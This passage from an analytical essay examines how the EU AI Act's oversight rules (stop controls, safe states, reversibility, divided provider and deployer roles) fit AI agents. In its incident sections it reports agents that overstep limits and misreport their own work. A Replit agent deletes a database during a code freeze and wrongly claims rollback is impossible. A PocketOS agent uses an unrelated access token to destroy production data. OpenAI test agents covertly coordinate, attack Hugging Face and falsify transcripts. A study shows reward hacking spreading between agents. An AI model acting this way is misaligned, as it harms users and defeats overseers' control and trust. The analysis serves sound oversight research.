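- The deployer must suspend its own use of the system under Article 26(5) if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk.
- The provider must, under Article 20(1), correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, if it has reason to think that the system breaches the Act.
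- The market surveillance authority can, under Article 79, order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, and can restrict or recall it itself if the company doesn't act.

None of the four has to be able to halt everything. The overseer can stop only what the vendor's controls allow. The employer can suspend its own use, but other customers' copies keep running with the same fault. The vendor can disable its product, but it doesn't run the models or the employer's mail service.

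The regulator has the widest legal power but the least direct control, because it acts by giving orders to companies. A recall can include disabling a system that is in use, and Article 82 lets the regulator act even against a system that complies with the Act. But companies may have up to 15 working days to comply, and the recruitment run, which takes ten hours, could finish before then. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise conclude that regulators, who oversee systems only intermittently, lack suitable tools for intervening in what agents do.

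The Act connects these parties mainly by requiring them to notify one another. A provider that takes corrective action, for instance, must tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, but nobody has to check that the system has stopped. Perez points out that these rules set the order in which companies hear about a problem, but not the order in which they should act.

Despite this division of powers, the vendor could build one control that halts the whole run, except for actions that other services had already accepted. The vendor's program directs all the work in the example, so a well-built stop in that program would leave both models with nothing further to do. On this view, a diligent vendor can make the Act's assumption true for this product.

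Stopping the system is harder when an agent passes work to agents that other companies run. The vendor's program can then only send those agents a request to stop. According to Zhu and Wang, under two widely used standards, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting them to each other, a cancellation is only a request and does not guarantee that the underlying work has ended.

Giving more people the power to stop an agent also makes it easier to impersonate one of them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop control for the recruitment agent therefore has to verify who is using it, preferably without adding minutes to the delay.

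### What counts as a reason to stop

Article 14(4)(e) doesn't specify what the overseer must see before using the stop control. This can be an advantage, because stopping the recruitment agent for an afternoon does the employer little harm, while many more emails would go out if the overseer had to prove a fault first. But without a specified threshold, even an overseer with strong evidence of a fault has no duty to act on it.

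Article 26(5) requires the employer to stop using the system when there is enough reason to, but Perez calls this trigger "self-judging" because the employer itself decides when that is. If the vendor's manual doesn't mention two-column scans, the employer may not think to check them.

Applicants may have better evidence than either company. A nurse whose rejection mentions eleven months of experience knows immediately that something is wrong, and the receptionist who answers her call may know too. Under Articles 85 and 86, she can complain to the market surveillance authority and ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. But the authority only has to take her complaint into account, and using either right does not stop the agent.

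Perez thinks this is the right design for an individual dispute, since someone contesting a decision wants a new decision rather than a halt to the model. A halt makes sense when the errors are systematic. Several similar complaints in one morning would be good evidence of a systematic error, but the Act doesn't require the employer to pass them to the overseer.

Under California's rules for oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A similar arrangement could work for an employer if it gave its receptionist a direct line to the overseer.

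### How rare binding stop requirements are

Most AI rules cover stopping a system less fully than the EU Act does. Of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey, seven have binding stop requirements, and only three of those address a system in operation: the EU Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older South Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four address something else. For instance, China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to stop producing and transmitting illegal content.

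The three laws differ in who can order a stop. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. A faulty recruitment agent would not meet that threshold. In Vietnam, the authorities can require a company to suspend a system temporarily after a serious incident. In the EU, only the overseer and the deployer have direct powers over the running system, and no public authority can order anyone to use the stop button. But of the binding laws in the survey, only the EU Act requires providers to build in a way to stop the system.

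The figure of seven out of 40 somewhat overstates the gap. About a dozen of the instruments are voluntary standards, principles or company policies, which could hardly contain a binding duty. Another 13 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address much the same problem. Counting these state laws as one would make the figure seven out of 28. Only three laws address a running system, however the instruments are counted.

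### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also studied how often anything stopped AI systems that had caused harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez then resolved their disagreements using rules he had registered in advance and, in hard cases, his own judgment. After he removed incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained.

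In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the kind Article 14(4)(e) requires. The rest came from companies withdrawing their own products (76), government orders (58), court orders (41) and cut-offs by platforms or cloud companies (34).

The 80% is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because a database of incidents will contain few cases in which someone pressed a button in time to prevent harm. Perez also didn't count a system as stopped if a company withdrew it after the harm was complete.

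He then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and Perez classified what was missing:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agents acting autonomously | 5 | 30 |

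The two lower rows overlap because some autonomous systems also caused physical harm. Overall, stopping the system was usually technically possible, but nobody had clear legal authority to do it or to make someone else do it. But for physical harms and autonomous agents, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means.

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez decided in advance to count harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in its reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. Reclassifying all of them is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the 80% figure partly reflects a judgment about deepfakes, which have little to do with stopping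 an agent.

The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez reviewed 24 of the harder cases in which both models agreed and changed the classification in five. He warns that the autonomy labels are among the least reliable in the study, and his registered plan did not include the breakdown by autonomy.

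The result for agents is the most relevant here, but it is mostly about physical machines. Of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles and eight were robots. Only six were software agents, too few to show whether products like the recruitment agent usually have a working stop.

Perez classified only two of the 1,213 incidents as involving a system that resisted a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both incidents can be explained without assuming that the system understood it was about to be stopped and planned to prevent it. The low number is mildly reassuring about the systems in use at the time, but half of the incidents in the database date from 2024 or earlier,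 when few companies used agents.

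## The assumption that stopping is safe and outputs can be reversed

Suppose the overseer's stop control works perfectly and halts the vendor's program and both models within a second. The rejection emails that the recruitment agent has already sent are still in applicants' inboxes, and one applicant's record may be half-finished. Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to come to a halt "in a safe state", which concerns harm that could still happen after the halt. Point (d) requires that the overseer be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", which covers harm that an output has already begun to cause. Software that only gives advice meets both requirements almost automatically.

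### Recommendations and acts

A bank clerk who distrusts a credit score can ignore it, and the score then has no effect on the borrower. The clerk can also override it by entering a different decision. Nothing needs to be reversed until somebody has acted on the score, and by then a person has had at least one chance to prevent the harm.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some regulation presumes an AI system affects the world only through the people who use it. Agents can act without a person in between. According to Nannini and colleagues, one feature that distinguishes agents is the ability to change things outside the system, for example by sending emails, altering databases or executing transactions. Their typical recruitment agent drafts rejection emails, which are still recommendations because a recruiter can delete them. The agent in the invented example sends the email itself,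 and disregarding or overriding the output afterwards does not help the applicant.

The better reading of point (d) is that reversing an output includes dealing with its effects, since Article 14(2) gives oversight the aim of preventing or minimising risks to people. A vendor could reply that the output is only the score, which the overseer can change at any time, and that may well satisfy the wording of point (d). But if the overseer corrects the nurse's score from 31 to 84, the nurse still has a rejection email and won't learn of the correction unless somebody writes to her. Even on the broader reading, the vendor can't provide a way to undo effects that are permanent.

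"Safe state" can also be read narrowly, to mean only that the program closes without corrupting its own files. On a broader reading, the system must leave nothing behind that could cause further harm. Perez found no law that settles the matter by specifying the order of steps in a shutdown, and almost none that requires a company to preserve anything when it stops a system. The one partial exception is a 2026 Chinese regulation on human-like chatbots, which requires providers to keep the relevant records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat.

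### Safe states in machinery and process plants

Engineers in older industries have had to define stopping more precisely. A machinery standard cited by Perez distinguishes an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop, in which the machine winds down before losing power. The safer choice depends on the machine and the danger. For ordinary halts, the escalators on Washington's metro used a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders didn't fall. An escalator's emergency button stops it at once, which can throw people off balance. That risk is reasonable when the steps have caught somebody's clothing, but not when staff are closing the station for the night.

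In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop may be more dangerous than an orderly one because the material inside is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the order of the shutdown in advance and build in layers of protection. An operator responds to the first alarm. If a measurement such as pressure still crosses a set threshold, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if that system fails. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards the safe state.

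The law supports this with rules about who carries out a shutdown. American regulations assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Even when a federal court halts dangerous work, the statute allows the staff needed to end it "in a safe and orderly manner" to be present.

A vendor could similarly write down, before an agent's first sale, what the employer's systems should look like after a halt and which steps lead there. Confirming that the agent had reached that condition would be harder than reading the pressure on a plant's gauge, because its unfinished work may be spread over a mailbox, a calendar and a database that belong to different companies. The agent must also be unable to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers, but only because it had accidentally shut the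 plant down.

The comparison is closest where other people depend on what the agent controls. In one of Perez's invented scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to return to capacity. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Article 14 contains no such instruction, although a halt that leaves a country short of water presumably wouldn't count as reaching a safe state.

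### What a halted agent leaves behind

When an agent halts, some of its effects are already complete, such as sent messages, payments and changed records. Others are still pending, such as scheduled tasks and instructions that another program has accepted but not yet carried out. The halt can also interrupt jobs partway, such as an update that has changed only two of the five fields in a record.

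The overseer's concern is how far people can repair each effect. They can undo some effects by restoring the earlier condition. For others, they can only compensate with a new action, and there are a few they can neither undo nor compensate for.

| Effect | What people can do about it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An email still in the queue | Undo: cancel it | Nothing |
| A wrong score in the database | Undo: restore the old value, if the database kept it | Decisions that somebody based on the score |
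| An interview slot booked by mistake | Undo: release it | Another candidate may have heard that no slots were left |
| A mistaken rejection email | Compensate: send a correction | The applicant may have accepted another job |
| A mistaken payment | Compensate: ask for the money back | Fees, delay or a refusal |
| A completed share sale | Compensate: buy the shares back | Any rise in the price |
| An applicant's medical details sent to a stranger | Final: ask the stranger to delete them | The stranger has read them |
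| Deleted data with no surviving copy | Final: rebuild what other records allow | Gaps |

How easily an action can be reversed depends on when someone tries to reverse it as much as on the type of action. A mistaken rejection of a job applicant is easy to correct within an hour but almost impossible to correct once someone else has started the job. Deleted files may be recoverable for only two days.

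### Rollback

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded condition. It can be very reliable within a single database. Programmers can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all or none take effect. If the agent halts after changing two of five fields, the database discards both changes. The usual way to undo changes that have already taken effect is to restore a backup.

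A transaction can't include an email on another company's server, and a backup doesn't help if it is missing, out of date or stored where the same mistake destroys it. Restoring a copy can also remove too much. The Stack (2025) quotes a warning that rollback on Replit, a service for building software with AI, also reverses the user's own edits and any later changes to the database. If the recruitment employer restored the previous night's records, it would remove the agent's faulty scores but also lose every note its recruiters had written that day.

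Restoring only one of several connected systems can leave its records inconsistent with the others. The employer's restored database would show that nobody had assessed the applicants, even though hundreds of them had received emails telling them the result. An employee who relied on the database might run the agent again and send them a second answer. To prevent this, the employer would need a separate record of the emails, preferably one that the agent can't change.

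The overseer also has to know that a rollback is possible. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). The engineer Vanlightly writes in the essay *Remediation* that the agent had described the data as gone forever. An overseer who believed the agent might have given up, so information about what is recoverable should come from the service that holds the data.

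### Compensating actions

When a task runs across several services, programmers can pair each step with a compensating action. Suppose the recruitment agent reserves an interview slot, marks the applicant as invited and sends the invitation. If the invitation was a mistake, the program works backwards by sending an apology, removing the mark and releasing the slot.

Cancelling the interview and sending an apology restores the employer's records, but the applicant has already received the invitation and may have arranged a day off work. If the apology fails to send, the applicant will still expect the cancelled interview. Some steps have no compensating action, such as when the agent has sent one applicant's CV to another.

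Compensation is also harder when an error affects many people. An employer that wrongly rejected two people can probably find two more interview slots. If the error affected 100 good candidates for five jobs, the employer can't offer all of them what they would have had.

### Stopping the recruitment agent halfway

With the three-minute delay from the previous section, six more applicants receive emails before the agent halts. If four of those are rejections, the overseer can check the four CVs in about eight minutes and write to anyone who deserved an interview. The employer may prefer to honor the two invitations even if the scores were wrong, which takes an hour or two and avoids disappointing the applicants. Six emails are therefore manageable if the employer notices quickly and knows which six they are.

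The half-updated database is easier to overlook. Suppose the agent enters each score with its seventh tool call and sends the email with its tenth. A halt after the seventh, eighth or ninth call leaves an applicant with a score but no answer. If the halt is equally likely to come after any of the ten calls, this happens 30% of the time. With ten copies of the agent running at once, the chance that none of them leaves such a record is

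0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

Restarting can cause further errors. If the agent resumes with the next application, the interrupted applicant may never hear back. If it repeats the interrupted application, it may send the same email twice, if the halt came just after the mail service accepted the first one. The usual remedy is to give each email a unique number so that the mail service can discard duplicates.

A glide stop would avoid the half-finished record by letting the agent complete its current application, which takes at most 30 seconds. But it would also send one more email, which might be wrong. A better design would stop the agent in a prescribed order, as in a process plant. The software would first block outgoing email and clear the mail queue, then complete or cancel the current change to the database, and then list every message sent since the suspected fault began. That would be a fair definition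 of a safe state for this agent. The vendor could automate most of these steps, but somebody would still have to train the overseer to use the list.

### Two deleted databases in 2026

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev stopped an agent partway through a job, and the clean-up did far more damage than the original mistake. Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a small setup error on a new laptop. Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his Substack, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to move a website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began creating them again. Grigorev noticed and cancelled the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

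Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates while he copied the old file to the new laptop. The agent switched to the old file, which listed the live resources of his online course platform, and ran Terraform's command to destroy them. This deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a faster response, he had bought a support plan that adds about 10% to his cloud bill.

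Grigorev's first stop was quick and sensible, but it left new and live resources side by side, and he had no prepared procedure for separating them. He had also seen the agent announce the destroy command and let it go ahead, because removing resources with the program that had made them seemed logical.

Two months later an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor and was doing a routine task in a test environment. When it hit a problem with login details, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to help. The volume also contained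 the backups, and the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Restoring the old copy also left newer customers out of the database, although the payment service was still billing them.

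Crane wrote that account before Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume at once. Deleting it that way also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters.

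Both companies got their data back because their host held a copy they hadn't known they could use. Two published cases can't show how often that happens, and data is among the easier things to restore because it is simple to copy. Recovering the data also didn't help the people who had already arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning.

### Delaying consequential actions

Engineers could make Article 14's assumption true more often by designing many more actions to stay reversible for a while. Railway's deletions, for example, were final through one interface and reversible through the other because of how the company had built each one. Perez suggests holding a transfer before it settles, keeping a deletion recoverable and delaying a message before it is sent. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous,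 as it might be when an agent blocks a stolen bank card.

Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to all deletions. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The main drawback is the extra storage, since people rarely need a deletion to be final immediately.

Holding emails briefly adds little delay. If the employer's mail service held each of the agent's emails for ten minutes, about 20 would be waiting at any moment. An overseer who halted the agent after three minutes and cleared the queue would catch all six extra emails. The ten-hour run would finish ten minutes later.

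A short hold doesn't help if the overseer takes hours to find the fault. The overseer checks applications more slowly than the agent completes them, so the delay between completion and checking grows throughout the run and reaches 30 working hours for the last of the 1,200. With one overseer, an employer that held every email until the overseer had checked the application would need more than a week to send them all. Applicants often wait that long, so the delay is probably acceptable in recruitment, but it would remove much of the benefit of the agent's speed.

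A hold causes a longer delay when each step depends on the one before. The 1,200 emails don't depend on one another, so holding each for an hour adds only an hour to the whole run. If an agent has to complete five purchases in sequence, and each must be final before the next can start, the same hold adds five hours.

Grigorev chose a stricter and more laborious remedy. His agents no longer run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and carries out every destructive step himself. Each night, his software restores a backup to check that it works, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.

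Delays are most useful for mistakes that people notice without being told. PocketOS contacted its host within ten minutes of losing its database, so a 48-hour hold would have been more than enough. But the nurse's rejection could have waited in a queue for two days and left it unchanged, because nobody had a reason to check whether the CV had been misread.

A delay also has to cover every route to the action. If the recruitment vendor built the hold into its own program, a fault in that program could bypass it, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed the 48-hour delay on Railway's website. The mail service is a better place for the hold. The employer controls that service's settings, but Article 14 puts the duty to design for oversight on the vendor.

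## The assumption that one operator is responsible for each decision

The AI Act handles this kind of divided control by giving the provider, the deployer and the overseers separate roles in overseeing one system. Nannini and colleagues note that one company can have two of these roles. An employer that builds its own recruitment agent and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

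These roles assume that one company supplies a system, another uses it, and the second company's staff oversee it. That describes a bank's credit-scoring program quite well, but it is less accurate for an agent made from several companies' models, where harm can result from many small contributions. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately address it.

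### Two reviewers for one identification

Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only in Article 14(5), which requires two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications. For every other high-risk system, the provider and deployer decide how many reviewers there are.

A second reviewer can catch many of the false matches that the first one confirms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But requiring both to confirm a match also means rejecting more true matches, nearly 10% if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5%. The benefit shrinks if both make the same mistakes, for example because they are looking at the same blurred image.

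The rule still assumes a single deployer, a single identification and an action taken only after the check. Even the Act's strictest form of review only adds another person to the usual model. In the recruitment example, a second check of every application would raise the reviewing time from 40 hours to 80, and both reviewers would still miss the error unless one of them opened the nurse's CV.

### When the customer becomes the provider

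The role of provider can pass from one company to another. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
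- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. This is reasonable in principle, because the company that created the new risk should have to deal with it. But a customer can change an agent's purpose with a one-line instruction, whereas building a stop procedure requires access to the software.

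Suppose the seller of a general office agent clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, and an employer uses the agent on its 1,200 applications anyway. If that counts as changing the intended purpose, the employer becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's responsibilities. It must arrange everything Article 14 requires, including a way to halt the agent in a safe state, for a product whose code it cannot change. Because the seller clearly ruled out this use, Article 25(2) exempts it from the usual duty to help a new provider.

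The lawful solution is for the employer not to use that product for hiring. This is sensible, but it relies on the employer knowing that a change of use can change the employer's legal role. It also doesn't help applicants the agent has already rejected.

It is also hard to say when a customer becomes a provider. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes personnel staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether their company has become the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary customers into providers. The paper's series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a cautious reading of the rules, but the rules are unclear on this point regardless.

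Substantial modification raises similar problems. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The answer is less clear if the retailer only changes the scoring weights on a settings page that the vendor supplied, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

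Because a foreseen change does not count, vendors can influence who must reassess the system later by describing its uses broadly or narrowly at the start. The Act also doesn't appear to require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so a vendor might keep sending updates without knowing that its customer has become the provider.

Agents can also end up serving a purpose that nobody chose. Suppose an employee asks an office agent to clear the backlog in the personnel mailbox, and the agent ranks the job applications it finds there and rejects most of them. Article 25 concerns a third party that modifies a system's purpose, but nobody at the company decided to use the agent for recruitment. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on these rules in June 2026.

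### Who contributed to the nurse's rejection

The roles are clearer in the main example, where the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. But when the nurse proves she has eleven years' experience, those labels don't explain how the agent came to reject her.

| | What it contributed | Information available | What could have been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-reading model | Reported eleven months instead of eleven years | The scanned CV | Its developer could have improved how it reads two-column scans |
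| Directing model | Gave a score of 31 and wrote the rejection | The summary and the job requirements | The vendor could have had it check the summary against the CV |
| Vendor | Combined the models and chose what each receives | Its own test results | It could have tested scanned CVs and made summaries quote their source |
| Employer | Accepted scans and paid for 30 hours of oversight | Every original CV | It could have asked applicants to type in their dates of employment |
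| Overseer | Let the rejection go out | The CV, if they opened it | They could have opened it |

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without a given act or omission. That test does not identify one responsible party here, because a different choice by almost any of these parties would probably have prevented the rejection. The CV-reading model introduced the mistake, but its developer may not have known that anyone would use it on nurses' CVs. The directing model's score was reasonable for someone with eleven months' experience. The overseer was the final check on the mistake but had less influence than any other party over how likely it was to occur.

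The vendor is the best candidate for the main responsibility because it picked both models, decided that the scoring model would not see the CV, and could test how the two worked together. The Act is therefore right to choose the provider in this case.

Article 25(4) also requires the vendor and each company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The agreement could include an emergency contact at the company that made the CV-reading model, so that an overseer who found a misread scan could learn whether others were affected. But Article 25(4) does not require such terms, and a small vendor may have to accept whatever a large model developer offers.

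Even with good contracts, someone has to work out where the fault began. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues on failures in systems with several agents. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain.

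At a success rate of 14.2%, an automated investigator would find the faulty step in about 15 of the roughly 104 applications that contain an error before the email goes out. Current models probably do better, and a misread date is easy to find once someone compares the summary with the CV. A fault that develops over several exchanges between models would be harder to locate.

### Adding an agent from another company

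The companies in the example so far can at least influence one another through contracts. Now suppose the recruitment agent also checks references, and asks an agent run by the nurse's former clinic how long she was employed there. The clinic's agent returns the length of her latest contract, eleven months, although she had worked there for eleven years on a series of contracts.

In this version, the CV-reading model reads the nurse's CV correctly. The clinic's agent gives a true answer about the contract, and the recruitment agent relies on a reference from a former employer, as its vendor intended. She is still rejected, because the two agents interpreted the same question differently.

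The employer has no authority over the clinic's agent, so it can't assign an overseer to the agent, inspect its logs or stop it. The clinic probably has no duties under Article 14, because a program that answers reference requests does not itself select job applicants.

Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, welcomes the Commission's draft rule that treats linked AI systems as one, but thinks it misses risks that arise between agents under separate control. Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. The recruitment vendor could examine its own agent's half of the conversation, but the Act provides no mechanism for the clinic to share the other half. Incident reports have a similar gap, because each provider reports what appears in its own logs.

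The problem remains even when one organization owns the whole arrangement. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. If the first vendor improves its estimates in a routine update, the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. No single change counts as a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed. The hospital can at least test the systems together or postpone the update, which the employer can't do with the clinic's agent.

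Nugteren cites an experiment in which two models combined produced insecure software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% when each worked separately. This is good evidence that testing models separately can miss what they do together, but weaker evidence about accidents, because the original study concerned adversaries who deliberately combine safe models for harmful ends.

The employer still controls how much it relies on the clinic's answer. Its vendor could make the employer's agent request the dates of every contract, or prevent it from lowering a score over a reference that conflicts with the CV. These precautions work for conflicts the vendor has thought of, but they don't let the overseer find out what the clinic's agent did.

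### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

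Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents began looking for ways to pass without solving the tasks. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks.

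The agents divided up the work, and one coordinated much of it. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others. Someone reading only one of these agents' transcripts might have seen an agent damaging its own chances for no obvious reason.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the attackers' access and rebuilt the affected machines. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack. Perez points out that a private company's own defences, rather than any law about AI, stopped the attack.

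The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems. On 20 July, it found evidence connecting its agents to the attack. This was four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

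OpenAI alone ran all of these agents, so it was clear who would be responsible once somebody had identified them. The difficulty was connecting what different people inside the company knew. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were also using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, after agents had caused an outage, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board or why the communication mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has since said it will clarify who can decide to pause or end such activity.

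This was an internal test with safeguards switched off, and the model that did most of the work was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for its products. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often commercial agents would attack anyone.

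It better illustrates how hard it can be to review a group of agents. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. If OpenAI is right, those logs would not have misled a reviewer, but the reviewer would still have needed to read many agents' work together to understand the attack.

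### How cheating spreads between agents

The OpenAI agents were not supposed to see one another's messages, but commercial agents often share work by design. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among agents that share work. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents and six leading models.

Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault. They could also break their instructions and cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

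| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in view | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

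Vaid traced the 33% in the second row to one sentence in the team's instructions, not to teamwork itself. The sentence stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it.

Other agents' work had a much larger effect. A vendor that tested this model alone would record a cheating rate of 7%, but could then sell a team in which nearly every agent copies the first successful cheat. Accurate test results for a single agent can therefore mislead the employer that buys the team.

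Reviewing finished work one item at a time is more effective than testing agents one at a time, because each cheat is still visible in the code. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the review did not stop cheating from spreading. Nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected" in the record, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there went on to cheat.

Something similar could happen if ten copies of the recruitment agent shared notes. Suppose the employer's database rejects any record without a start date, so one copy guesses the date when it can't read a scan. The other copies see that the database accepted the record and do the same. An overseer who opened one of these applications would find one wrong date, but would need to compare several applications or read the shared notes to see that the copies were all guessing.

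The results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks. Three rounds after the first exposure, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with about 30% when they stayed silent.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments show that agents can behave very differently in groups, but not how often this would happen in recruitment.

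### The overseer as a liability sponge

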